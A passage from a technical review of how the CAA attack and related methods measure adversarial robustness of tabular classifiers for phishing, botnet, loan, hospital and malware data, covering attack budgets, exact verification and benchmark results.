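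Simonetto and colleagues write that more generations reduce robust accuracy in only four of the 20 settings: VIME and STG on the phishing data, and VIME and RLN on the botnet data. Their table shows 13 reductions between 100 and 1,000 generations, 12 of them larger than one point. The four they name have the largest drops, from 14.3 to 94.0 points, so they may have meant only the large ones. Even then, TabNet on the phishing data deserves a mention, because 110 of 1,000 phishing addresses survive the default attack and only 3 survive the longer one.

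Across all 20 settings, average robust accuracy falls from 37.7% to 27.6%. Two botnet models account for two-thirds of this drop, but accuracy in the other 18 settings still falls by 3.7 points on average. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy by only about 1.7 points more than the better single attack did. The length of the evolutionary search therefore affects CAA's strength much more than the combination does.

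Even 1,000 generations may not be enough. VIME drops another 6.2 points on the phishing data between 200 and 1,000 generations, and nothing in the results suggests that the decline would stop there. A search of 1,000 generations makes about 100,000 queries per row, but according to Carlini and colleagues, attacks that can't use gradients often need more than that on images.

### Defended models

CAA's default results for adversarially trained models have the same problem. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 alone, varying the number of generations and the number of new candidates per generation. Doubling the generations had almost the same effect as doubling the candidates. Doubling both, which quadruples the queries, lowered the robust accuracy of the three defended phishing models.

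| Defended model, phishing data | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 (default) | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 83.4 | 56.3 | 40.3 |
| TabTransformer | 82.7 | 56.8 | 41.5 |
| VIME | 83.6 | 70.0 | 58.9 |

According to the preprint's text, quadrupling the default budget halves the accuracy of RLN and TabTransformer, but the actual reductions are 28% and 27%. Accuracy does halve between the smallest budget and the largest, which is 16 times larger. The default search overstated the robustness of these defences by at least 11 to 16 points. CAA's default results on the same models are within half a point of MoEvA2's, so they overstate robustness by nearly as much.

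Adversarial training held up much better on the botnet data. With four times the default queries, MoEvA2 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary RLN and VIME models to about 1%, but that of the defended ones only to 96.8% and 90.7%. This is good evidence that the defence makes the search harder, but weaker evidence that the defended models have few adversarial examples, since the ordinary RLN also looked safe until the search passed 100 generations. Neither paper reports results for the defended models at 1,000 generations.

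### Why a longer search does worse on loans

In the preprint, MoEvA2 without CAPGD gets weaker against the three ordinary loan models when it runs for longer.

| Generations × new candidates | Queries per row | RLN | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 1.7 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| 100 × 100 (default) | 10,000 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 26.9 |
| 100 × 200 | 20,000 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 30.8 |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 5.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
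| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 7.6 | 17.9 | 33.2 |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that a larger budget "does not significantly impact" the attack on loans. That is reasonable for the defended RLN and TabTransformer, whose accuracy hardly changes, but not for the undefended RLN, where the default search leaves 6 loans in 1,000 correctly classified and a search with four times the queries leaves 76. The default budget also gives the lowest robust accuracy on all six loan models, including the three defended ones.

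A longer search has at least as many chances to find a valid example, so it must be losing some that it has found. The most likely cause is that MoEvA2 returns only its last population, and selection can discard valid rows in each extra generation. This would especially affect the loan data, where MoEvA2 usually breaks two of the equations. Valid rows are probably rare in its population there, which makes them harder to replace than on the phishing data.

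The way CAA chooses a row from the last population could also contribute, if it favours rows that fool the model more convincingly but break a constraint. Neither paper tests these explanations. A simple test would be to save every valid example as soon as it appears. With the same random draws, a longer run could then never do worse than a shorter one, so any remaining deterioration would need another explanation.

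CAPGD hides much of this problem in the full CAA. RLN's robust accuracy on the loan data stays at 0.0% for every number of generations, because CAPGD breaks nearly all of the rows before MoEvA2 starts. The attack on TabTransformer relies more on MoEvA2, and robust accuracy under CAA rises from 7.9% at the default to 10.5% at 1,000 generations, even though a larger budget should lower it.

### More iterations for CAPGD

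Giving CAPGD more iterations has a smaller but more consistent effect. When Simonetto and colleagues increased its iterations within CAA from 10 to 100, robust accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. The largest drop was 3.7 points, for TabNet on the hospital data (from 5.3% to 1.6%), although the paper's text gives the maximum as 3.5.

Eight settings did not improve. Five are on the botnet data, where CAPGD still finds no adversarial examples after 100 iterations. The other three are RLN on the loan data, which was already at zero, and the STG models on the phishing and loan data.

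CAPGD alone can benefit from more than 10 iterations, despite the small average. In the preprint, raising its iterations from 10 to 100 cut robust accuracy on the loan data from 26.5% to 0.3% for RLN and from 47.7% to 19.3% for TabTransformer. The same change lowered robust accuracy under the preprint's three-stage CAA only from 0.1% to 0.0% for RLN and from 13.5% to 11.4% for TabTransformer, because MoEvA2 already broke most of the rows that the shorter gradient search missed. A longer first stage could still save time by leaving fewer rows for MoEvA2, but neither paper measures this.

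On the hospital data, extra CAPGD iterations seem to be a better use of time than extra MoEvA2 generations. Ten times as many iterations lower robust accuracy by 3.0 points on average, compared with 3.4 points for ten times as many generations. CAPGD took 16 seconds in total on the five hospital models, so 100 iterations should take under three minutes. The longer MoEvA2 search would take roughly half an hour at its default speed.

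More iterations can also make CAPGD slightly worse. In the preprint, RLN's robust accuracy on the phishing data was 9.3% after 20 iterations of CAPGD and 11.6% after 100. CAPGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations, so a run of 100 keeps its large first step size until iteration 22. It therefore follows a different path from a run of 20 and can miss examples that the shorter run finds.

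Neither sweep varies the number of starting points. CAPGD has only one random start, whereas Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starts have worked well on images. Removing the random start weakened CAPGD, so adding more might help.

### A larger perturbation limit

Unlike the length of the search, ε is part of the definition of worst-case robust accuracy, so changing it changes the correct answer. It can only change it in one direction, though. Take two limits, with ε₁ smaller than ε₂. Any change within ε₁ of the original row is also within ε₂, and the domain constraints Ω are the same for both, so the sets of allowed changes are nested:

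Δ_ε₁(x) ⊆ Δ_ε₂(x)

If some change in the smaller set makes the model misclassify a row, the same change is available in the larger set. Every row that can be broken at ε₁ can therefore be broken at ε₂ too. Writing W(ε) for worst-case robust accuracy,

W(ε₂) ≤ W(ε₁)

If an attack always found an adversarial example when one existed, raising the perturbation limit would never lower its success rate. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise checking that a larger limit raises the success rate, and they treat any decrease as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. Simonetto and colleagues tried four values of the limit, ε, and kept the other budgets at their defaults. Eight of the settings follow.

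| Dataset | Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | VIME | 69.7 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| WIDS | RLN | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| LCLD | STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| LCLD | VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

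CAA violates the rule in the four middle rows, from WIDS/TabNet to LCLD/VIME. The clearest case is STG on the loan data, where robust accuracy rises from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5. Since CAA's figure at ε = 1 is an upper bound on W(1), and W(5) cannot exceed W(1),

W(5) ≤ W(1) ≤ 38.5

At ε = 5, CAA therefore overstates worst-case robust accuracy by at least 10.4 points, missing valid adversarial examples for at least 104 of 1,000 bad loans. The overstatement is at least 4.9 points for TabTransformer on the loans and at least 3.3 points for TabNet on the hospital data. These errors are much larger than the variation between runs, whose standard deviation is at most 0.9 points in these cases.

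Simonetto and colleagues report that a larger ε reduces robust accuracy in 16 of the 20 settings. Comparing ε = 0.5 with ε = 5 gives that count, but it misses the rise after ε = 1 in these four settings, because accuracy in each is still slightly lower at 5 than at 0.5.

The rise probably comes from CAPGD, whose steps grow with ε and may jump over adversarial examples that it found with smaller steps. Its first step is 2ε, which is 10 at ε = 5, while no two loan applications can be more than 6.86 apart. Even if CAPGD halved the step at every checkpoint, the last of its ten steps would still be ε/16, or about 0.31, compared with 0.03 at the default ε. MoEvA2 is a less likely cause because it minimizes the distance whatever ε is, so a larger ε mainly means that more of its final rows pass the check. Two botnet models fit this account, since CAPGD contributes nothing there and their robust accuracy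 is exactly the same at ε = 1 and ε = 5.

The older CPGD attack, whose steps also scale with ε, has a similar problem. In the preprint's phishing results, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 raised RLN's robust accuracy under CPGD from 21.7% to 28.9%. Conflicts between the instalment formula and the boundary constraints may add to the difficulty on the loan data, but they can't explain TabNet's result on the hospital data, which has no equations for CAPGD to repair.

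A tester can avoid this error without knowing its cause. They could run CAA at a small ε first, keep every success, and attack only the surviving examples at the next larger ε. Robust accuracy could then never rise with ε. The same approach works for longer searches, since every run at the same ε gives an upper bound on the same worst-case robust accuracy. Averaging the lowest published robust accuracy for each setting at ε = 0.5 gives 27.2%. CAA's default average of 37.7% is therefore at least 10.5 points above the worst case.

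Results at several values of ε also give more information about the models. On the phishing data, TabTransformer has higher robust accuracy than TabNet at ε = 0.25 (31.5% against 21.9%) but slightly lower at 0.5 (8.9% against 11.0%). Because a comparison at a single value can depend on an arbitrary choice, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how researchers compare attacks, favours plotting robust accuracy against ε. The largest value, 5, is useful mainly for testing the attack. It would let an applicant rewrite most of a loan application, and the true risk of default would probably change too.

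### The botnet model that never breaks

On the botnet data, STG's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy of 95.3% in every experiment. So CAA did not break any row that the model classified correctly, even with 100 iterations of CAPGD, 1,000 generations of MoEvA2 or an ε of 5. TabTransformer has the same robust accuracy at the default budget but drops to 86.5% at ε = 5.

For an image classifier, a result like STG's would be very suspicious. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the perturbation limit. An attack that still fails on some images is probably broken, because without a limit any attack should eventually succeed on every image, if only by replacing the image with one from another class.

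This check exposed a weak evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers. Its developers had claimed that attacks could not exceed a 30% success rate even if they changed pixels by twice the valid range. In several places on their plots, the success rate also fell as the perturbation budget grew. Carlini pointed out both problems in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), and his attack reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

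The same reasoning doesn't carry over to tables, because an attacker may be unable to replace a row with one from the other class. Suppose STG's prediction depends only on the immutable features of the botnet data. Every row that the attacker is allowed to create then has the same values for the features that matter, so

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in Δ(x)

no matter how large ε is. No attack could succeed, and worst-case robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy. STG's feature-selection gates could produce exactly this situation.

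STG might also be unbreakable even if it uses some features that an attacker can change. An attacker can add connections to the botnet traffic but not remove them. If STG treats traffic with more connections as more suspicious, adding them only makes detection more likely.

The data rules alone do not protect the botnet rows. With 1,000 generations, CAA breaks all or nearly all of them for RLN, VIME and TabNet. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues also broke every botnet row they attacked on another neural network, although they used an ε of 4. If STG really is unbreakable, it must be because of something about the trained model.

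Another, less reassuring possibility is that the attacks fail because STG's botnet probability is so high that it rounds to exactly 1. Small improvements then wouldn't change the score, and MoEvA2 couldn't rank its candidates. CAPGD wouldn't help, because a single botnet equation is enough to stop it. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacks that use only the predicted label when a model's scores are uninformative, but neither CAA paper includes one.

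The budget experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also change only one budget at a time, so no run combines a large ε with a long search. Even an ε of 5 is well short of the distance of about 20.8 needed to change all 432 mutable features by their full range. Checking which gates are closed in the trained model would be a more direct test. If every mutable feature is shut out, the equation above settles the question. If some are still open, only a proof that no valid adversarial example exists could confirm the 95.3%.

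## What theory and exact methods say about the worst case

Only a certificate could confirm STG's result on the botnet data. A certificate is a proof that the model correctly classifies every version of a row that the attacker is allowed to create. If A is the robust accuracy under an attack, V the share of rows with a certificate and W the worst-case robust accuracy, then

V ≤ W ≤ A

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 rows correctly, an attack breaks 600 of those, and a verifier proves another 250 safe, leaving 50 unresolved. Worst-case robust accuracy is between 25% and 30%, so the attack's estimate of 30% is at most five points too high.

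Simonetto and colleagues report no certificates in either version of the CAA study, so their robust accuracy figures are known to equal the worst-case accuracy W only where they reach zero, as for TabNet on the botnet data. For STG on the same data, W could be anything from 0% to 95.3%.

Exact methods can sometimes close the gap completely. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested a handwritten-digit classifier against changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and a certificate for every other image, so the worst-case accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

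A certificate covers only the changes it was computed for. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that makes changes larger than the certified distance but still imperceptible to people. A certificate for a tabular model depends on the perturbation limit and on a correct list of domain constraints.

### Graph search with a guarantee

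BF\*, the graph search that Simonetto and colleagues compared with CAA, comes from *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018), which does offer proofs. The paper treats an attack as a shortest-path problem. Each state in the graph is a row that could exist. An edge leads from one row to another if the attacker can get there with one permitted change, and its weight is the cost of that change. The lowest-cost path from the original row to a misclassified one gives the lowest-cost adversarial example.

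BF\* keeps a list of rows that it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the row with the lowest score and returns it if the model misclassifies it. Otherwise, it adds the row's neighbours to the list. The guarantee depends on the score, which is calculated from *g*, the cost so far, and *h*, an estimate of the remaining cost.

| Search | Score | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | g | Finds the cheapest adversarial example |
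| A\* | g + h | Finds the cheapest, if *h* is never too high |
| Weighted A\* | g + w · h, with w > 1 | Costs at most *w* times the cheapest, under the same condition |
| Greedy best-first | h | None |

A\* needs an estimate that is never too high to guarantee that it returns the lowest-cost example. If it were about to return an example that costs 5 when another costs 4, some row on the path to the example that costs 4 would still be on the list. Because the estimate is never too high, that row's score would be at most 4, so A\* would have examined it first.

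Kulynych and colleagues get such an estimate by ignoring the domain constraints and measuring the distance to the model's decision boundary. Take a linear bot detector that accepts an account when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive. An account with both features at zero scores −5. If cost is the sum of the changes, the lowest-cost way to reach the boundary is to raise *b* by 5/4, so *h* is 1.25. If the features can change only in steps of 0.5, the true cost is 1.5. Constraints can only rule out some changes, so *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost.

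An optimal search can also certify a row as safe when its cheapest adversarial example costs more than the attacker can spend. In one experiment, Kulynych and colleagues let an attacker buy only tweets, replies, likes and retweets for a Twitter bot. Uniform-cost search found a way past the detector for 70% of the bot accounts. Because the search can cover the whole finite graph, its failure on the other 30% means they had no adversarial example under those rules.

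Ignoring the domain constraints would have made the detector look much weaker. In an earlier experiment where more features could be changed, the true minimum distance was up to 26 times the distance calculated without constraints.

### Why the BF\* run against CAA has no guarantee

With 150 bins per feature, ten numerical features alone give about 6 × 10²¹ rows. BF\* is limited to 100 iterations, so it can examine at most 100 of them. If it finds nothing, that is very little evidence about the rest.

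The bins are another problem because a grid can miss adversarial examples that lie between its points, as Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Equations make this worse because they can require exact values. If a loan's monthly instalment must be 332.14, the 150 available values are unlikely to include it.

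BF\* ignores relation constraints, so it may also stop at a misclassified row with more open accounts than total accounts, even if a valid adversarial example was a few steps further on.

The cost of a path may also differ from the L2 distance. Changing two features by 0.3 each gives a summed cost of 0.6 but an L2 distance of only 0.42. A search that applies the limit of 0.5 to the summed cost, as Kireev and colleagues' version does, would reject a row that the L2 limit allows.

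To keep its guarantee, A\* needs an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. A short formula gives this estimate for a linear model, but a neural network requires verification methods that take a lot of computation. Kulynych and colleagues tried an estimate based on the gradient, which takes less computation but can be too high, so the guarantee no longer holds. Simonetto and colleagues do not state which estimate they used.

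A search without a guarantee may still do well on most rows. Kireev and colleagues compared a greedy search with uniform-cost search and found that the greedy search's examples cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median example was optimal, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. With a fixed budget, the greedy search would wrongly count some of those rows as safe. The experiments treated the changeable features as independent, so they don't show how well a greedy search would perform under relation constraints.

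### Exact verification with integer programming

Another exact method is mixed-integer linear programming. It represents the model and the constraints as one set of linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then checks whether any row satisfies them all.

Consider an invented network with two inputs, open accounts *o* and total accounts *t*, and one hidden unit:

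p = 2o − t − 1

h = max(0, p)

The max(0, p) step is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. Suppose the network accepts an application when *h* exceeds 5.5. The original applicant has four open accounts out of five, so *h* is 2 and the network rejects the application. The attacker can change each number by at most 2, and *o* cannot exceed *t*.

The ReLU is the only part that isn't linear. Within the allowed ranges, *p* lies between −4 and 8. Tjeng and colleagues' encoding adds a variable *a* that must be 0 or 1, which gives the following system:

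2 ≤ o ≤ 6, 3 ≤ t ≤ 7, o ≤ t

p = 2o − t − 1

h ≥ p, h ≥ 0, h ≤ p + 4(1 − a), h ≤ 8a

h > 5.5

If *a* is 0, the inequalities force *h* to be 0, which is too low. If *a* is 1, they force *h* to equal *p*. The largest legal value of *p* is 5, with six open accounts out of six, which is also too low. The system therefore has no solution, which proves the row is safe.

Without the rule o ≤ t, the solver would return six open accounts out of a total of three, with *h* equal to 8. If the attacker could change each number by 3, the solver would return seven open accounts out of seven, which satisfies the rule and gives an *h* of 6. The same method therefore produces either a certificate or a valid adversarial example.

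Each ReLU that could be either on or off adds a 0-or-1 variable. With 50 of them, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, although solvers can usually rule out many at once. Faster methods, called incomplete verifiers, avoid the combinations by approximating the network. For example, they might let *a* take any value between 0 and 1. In the invented network, *h* could then reach 6 when *p* is 5 and *a* is 0.75, so the approximation would fail to prove that the row is safe, even though it is.

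Tight limits on each unit help the solver a lot. If it first works out that *p* cannot legally exceed 5, the proof is complete without considering *a*. In a related test on handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits over all possible images instead of only the allowed changes, and the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Domain constraints narrow the set of allowed rows further, so they might sometimes make verification easier.

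### Which CAA settings would fit

Most of CAA's domain constraints are suitable for this kind of solver.

| Constraint | Encoding | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | Fix the variable at its original value | All datasets |
| Boundary | Two inequalities | All datasets |
| Whole number or category | Whole-number or 0-or-1 variables | Depends on the features |
| Linear relation | One equation or inequality | All 360 on CTU, 30 on WIDS, 7 on URL, 3 on LCLD |
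| If-then rule | One extra 0-or-1 variable | 7 on URL |
| Non-linear relation | Exact only in special cases | 7 on LCLD |

The instalment formula may be one of the special cases. If the attacker cannot change the interest rate, the instalment is a fixed multiple of the loan amount for each term. At 1% a month, it is 0.0332 times the loan over 36 months and 0.0222 times over 60 months, so one 0-or-1 variable can represent the choice of term. If the attacker can also change the rate, the formula multiplies two variables and is no longer linear.

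A verifier can also leave out a constraint that it cannot encode. This only gives the attacker more options, so any row that is safe without the constraint is also safe with it. However, if the solver finds an adversarial example that violates the omitted constraint, the row remains unresolved.

The L2 limit requires a solver that can handle squared terms. The alternative is to let each feature move separately by up to ε, which allows every change within the L2 limit and many more. On CTU, with 432 changeable features and an ε of 0.5, this would include rows at an L2 distance of up to 10.4 from the original. It may be possible to prove only a few rows safe against such large changes.

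Whether the models suit exact verification depends partly on their activation functions, which Simonetto and colleagues do not state. RLN, VIME and STG should be suitable if their hidden layers use ReLUs. STG's gates are random only during training, and afterwards they are constants that multiply the inputs, which is a linear operation. STG on CTU, where all the relations are linear, is therefore a particularly good candidate.

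Attention layers are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. TabNet uses them to select features at every step. TabTransformer applies attention only to categorical features, which may make it easier to verify. If each category has its own 0-or-1 column, switching categories moves the row a distance of about 1.41, well above the default limit of 0.5. No attack within the limit could then switch a category, so the attention output would be constant for each row and the solver would only have to handle the remaining layers.

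Exact methods also exist for tree-based models. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* uses integer programming to find the nearest adversarial example for random forests and boosted trees, under a wide range of constraints. This method could show how many bad loans are truly safe from attack on the random forest where MoEvA2 did much worse than transferred examples.

Nobody seems to have published certificates for any of CAA's 20 settings under their full domain constraints, although verification is an active field. Its main competition reached its sixth edition with *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and *NNV3* (2026) extends a verification tool to new architectures and domains.

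### Attacks tailored to a defence

Without certificates, the best check on a standard attack is a stronger one designed for the particular model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed such attacks for thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what the original papers had reported, and most of the defences added no robustness. Nearly all of the original papers had included attacks tailored to their own defence, but these were too weak.

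One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. If *k* is 2, the values 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the input then raises 2.9 to 3.1, the result is 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. These jumps make the gradient almost useless, so a gradient attack fails even when adversarial examples are close by. Tramèr and colleagues stress the choice of search method for defences like this, and found that attacks using only the model's outputs sometimes work better than gradient attacks.

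No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that tailored attacks "cannot be automated". They compared their results with the defences' own evaluations, not with AutoAttack, so the results don't measure how much AutoAttack misses, but they do suggest that any fixed set of attacks will miss weaknesses in some defences.

To see why, suppose we run any attack with no random steps against a model that is always right. We then change the model so that it misclassifies one allowed row that the attack did not try, along with a tiny region around that row. The attack receives the same scores and gradients as before, so it tries the same rows and never finds the adversarial example that now exists.

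Randomness reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose a model rounds its botnet probability to 0 or 1 before returning it. CAPGD then has no useful gradient, and MoEvA2 cannot tell which candidates are closer to success. If one candidate in 100,000 is a valid adversarial example, the chance of missing them all in 10,000 independent tries is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

A tailored attack would simply read the probability before rounding, which is fair in the white-box setting.

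The yes-or-no features that Simonetto and colleagues added as a defence in 2021 might have a similar weakness. An attacker who knows the rule behind them could recompute them after every mutation, much as CAPGD's repair step does for equations, so MoEvA2 would not have to find matching values by chance.

All of this is consistent with Simonetto and colleagues' proposal that CAA serve as a minimum test for new defences. If CAA breaks a defence, the adversarial examples prove it is vulnerable, and there is no need to design an attack specifically for it. If the defence survives, its developers have a reason to try one. It would be a mistake to report robust accuracy under CAA as worst-case accuracy.

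### Possible improvements to CAA

The easiest improvement would be to save every valid adversarial example as soon as either attack finds it. Tramèr and colleagues warn against objectives whose highest value may not correspond to a successful attack, and CAPGD's objective has this flaw. Suppose one row has a model error of 3.0 and a penalty of 0.2, while another has an error of 1.0 and no penalty. The model misclassifies both, but only the second is valid. CAPGD keeps the first because its score, 3.0 minus 0.2, is higher than 1.0, and CAA then rejects it. Even a perfect search for the highest value would fail here. Trying several penalty weights would also help, because some would give the valid row the higher score.

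CAPGD could also use a different loss, the difference between the model's raw scores. Unlike AutoAttack's DLR loss, this difference works with two classes, and it would still give a useful gradient when the model is extremely confident.

CAPGD could use more random starts and still run faster than MoEvA2. With two starting points, it takes 73 seconds in total across the 20 settings, so eleven would take about 400 seconds, compared with 1,696 for MoEvA2. The benefit is uncertain because each extra start is likely to add less than the one before. Even the attack with 180 restarts barely beat AutoAttack.

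A more ambitious change would be to start MoEvA2 from CAPGD's near misses. Work in other fields offers some evidence that gradients can guide a search. Kulynych and colleagues describe an attack on text classifiers that uses gradients to choose which changes to explore. In their own bot-detection experiment, a gradient-based estimate let A\* find minimal-cost adversarial examples while examining fewer rows than uniform-cost search. But computing the gradients took so long that the attack was no faster unless they used weighted A\*, which weakened the guarantee of minimal cost.

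Running time is also the main argument against starting CAA's search from near misses. To keep every success of the present version, CAA would have to run both the ordinary search and the new one on the rows where CAPGD fails, which would add roughly 1,000 seconds to the current 1,266. Doubling the number of generations would add about the same time and is already known to work very well against some models, so starting from near misses would be worthwhile only if it worked better.

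Adding another heuristic attack may achieve little, as happened with BF\*. An exact solver would be a more useful third stage, because it can also prove that rows are safe. Tjeng and colleagues suggest using exact verifiers on inputs that neither attacks nor faster verifiers can resolve, which fits how CAA saves its slowest method for last.

STG on the botnet data would be a manageable place to start. The test set has about 400 botnet rows, and STG classifies about 380 of them correctly. With Tjeng and colleagues' limit of 1,200 seconds per input, checking those 380 would take at most 127 hours, or about four hours if 32 cores worked on separate rows. The solver might run out of time on some rows, but each row it resolved would narrow the present range of 0% to 95.3%.

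## What later studies found when they used CAA

Later studies have mostly used CAA to measure the robust accuracy of new models or defences, which doesn't test CAA itself. Testing it requires comparing it with something else, such as a longer search, a rival attack or adversarial examples from another source. The later studies include a few such comparisons, though not always intentionally.

### TabularBench

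In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) made CAA the standard attack for a public benchmark with a leaderboard. They added a malware dataset to the original four and trained each of the five architectures with and without adversarial training. They also tried adding synthetic rows from six methods. Their appendix gives results for 270 models on the original datasets.

For models trained without synthetic data, the benchmark's results are almost all the same as in the CAA paper, so they don't confirm it independently. The one large difference is STG on the hospital data, where the benchmark's main table gives a robust accuracy of 50.3% instead of 63.8%. This is probably a copying error, because the benchmark's appendix gives 63.8%, and 50.3% is also the value for VIME in the next column of the main table.

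To test how much CAA gains from taking the domain constraints into account, Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark also includes an attack that ignores them, with any invalid row counted as a failure. This attack did not lower the accuracy of any of the 70 loan models. On the phishing data, the ordinary RLN model's accuracy was 90.1% under this attack and 10.8% under CAA. But after adversarial training without synthetic rows, accuracy under the two attacks was within three points for all five phishing models.

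Training on synthetic rows had mixed effects. Rows from GOGGLE, a generator that learns how features depend on one another, raised the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained RLN from 56.2% to 66.1% on the phishing data but cut it from 63.0% to 32.0% on the loan data. Cutmix, the simplest method, was the best choice in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture.

Simonetto and colleagues then varied the attack budget for the best defended models. On the phishing data, models with both adversarial training and synthetic rows stayed robust when either of CAA's searches ran longer. At a perturbation limit of 5, the best TabNet with both defenses kept more than 40% robust accuracy, while TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to zero.

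### High scores from false alarms

The CAA paper's figures don't show whether several defended models score well only because they assign nearly every row to the attacked class. TabularBench also publishes overall accuracy, so readers can calculate the false-alarm rate, the share of rows in the other class that the model wrongly flags.

| Dataset | Model | Training | Robust accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) |
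|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | STG | Ordinary | 58.0 | 9 |
| URL | STG | Adversarial | 90.0 | 22 |
| URL | TabNet | Ordinary | 11.0 | 5 |
| URL | TabNet | Adversarial | 91.8 | 59 |
| LCLD | VIME | Ordinary | 2.4 | 36 |
| LCLD | VIME | Adversarial, with CT-GAN rows | 76.8 | 53 |
| WIDS | TabNet | Ordinary | 5.3 | 22 |
| WIDS | TabNet | Adversarial | 58.4 | 98 |

The adversarially trained TabNet predicts death for 98% of the patients who survived, so its robust accuracy of 58.4% is not meaningful. On the phishing data, it flags most legitimate addresses as phishing. RLN's improvement on that data is more convincing, since adversarial training raises its robust accuracy from 10.8% to 56.2% while its false alarm rate increases only from about 6% to 9%.

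Seventeen of the 270 models have a robust accuracy of 100.0%, and all 17 assign almost every row to the attacked class. Models that behave this way can rank highly on the leaderboard. In a 2024 screenshot sorted by robust accuracy, the top STG model for botnet detection scores 98.3%, but its overall accuracy is 43.6% and only about 1 in 79 of its alarms is correct. A careful reader can spot the problem because the overall accuracy appears in the same row. This isn't a flaw in CAA, because such a model is hard to fool in the direction that CAA tests.

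The benchmark's finding that CT-GAN rows give the best clean performance has the same problem, because clean accuracy here also covers only the attacked class. AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes across all thresholds, and RLN's AUC is lower with CT-GAN rows on three of the four datasets.

### A clue about the unbreakable botnet model

TabularBench's results may also help explain why CAA never breaks STG on the botnet data. The test set has 407 botnet rows. Twelve models from three architectures, including the ordinary STG, each catch 388 of them and raise seven false alarms. Since these models learn in different ways but get the same counts, they have probably all learned the same simple pattern in the data.

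CAA lowers the accuracy of only one of the twelve models, a TabTransformer trained with Cutmix, and only by 0.4 points. That would make sense if the pattern depends mainly on features the attacker can't change. But this can't fully explain the results for every model, because the ordinary TabTransformer is also one of the twelve, and CAA succeeds on some of its rows at a perturbation limit of 5.

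### The malware models

The malware dataset has 17,584 programs, each described by 24,222 features. The features include the libraries and functions the program imports, and the share of the file that each possible byte value takes up. CAA barely affects any of the models.

| Training | Result | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 99 |
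| Ordinary | CAA | 94 | 94 | 95 | 93 | 97 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 95 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 99 |
| Adversarial | CAA | 95 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 99 |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that all the malware models are "completely robust" and leave them out of their study of stronger defences. The default result is too weak to support that conclusion, because the attack could also have failed for two other reasons.

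The perturbation limit allows very little change to a program. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the greatest possible distance between two programs is √24,222, or about 156. The default limit of 0.5 is 0.3% of that, compared with 7% for the loan data. If the imports are yes-or-no features, as seems likely, adding one is a distance of 1, which exceeds the limit. Yet adding an unused import is probably one of the easier changes for a malware author to make. A limit of 5 would allow 25 such changes.

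The models could therefore be robust within the limit and still be easy to evade in practice. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* raises the related difficulty that a malware file's features only describe the file, so a valid row is not itself a working program.

The other possible reason is that the search is too short. MoEvA2 tries about 10,000 changed rows per program, which is less than half the number of features. The botnet data has only 756 features, and even there the default search made RLN look almost unbreakable. CAPGD may also struggle with the constraints. Each of the seven constraints involves most of the features, and a single equation with 90 features stopped CAPGD on the botnet data.

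### Tabular foundation models

The foundation-model study provides better evidence about CAA's second stage. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. It classifies a new row using a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. The study tests two models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 rows. These models accept at most 500 features, which rules out the botnet and malware data. The attacks use CAA's default budgets and a perturbation limit of 0.5.

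| Dataset | Model | Clean | CAPGD | CAA | Further drop from the search stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
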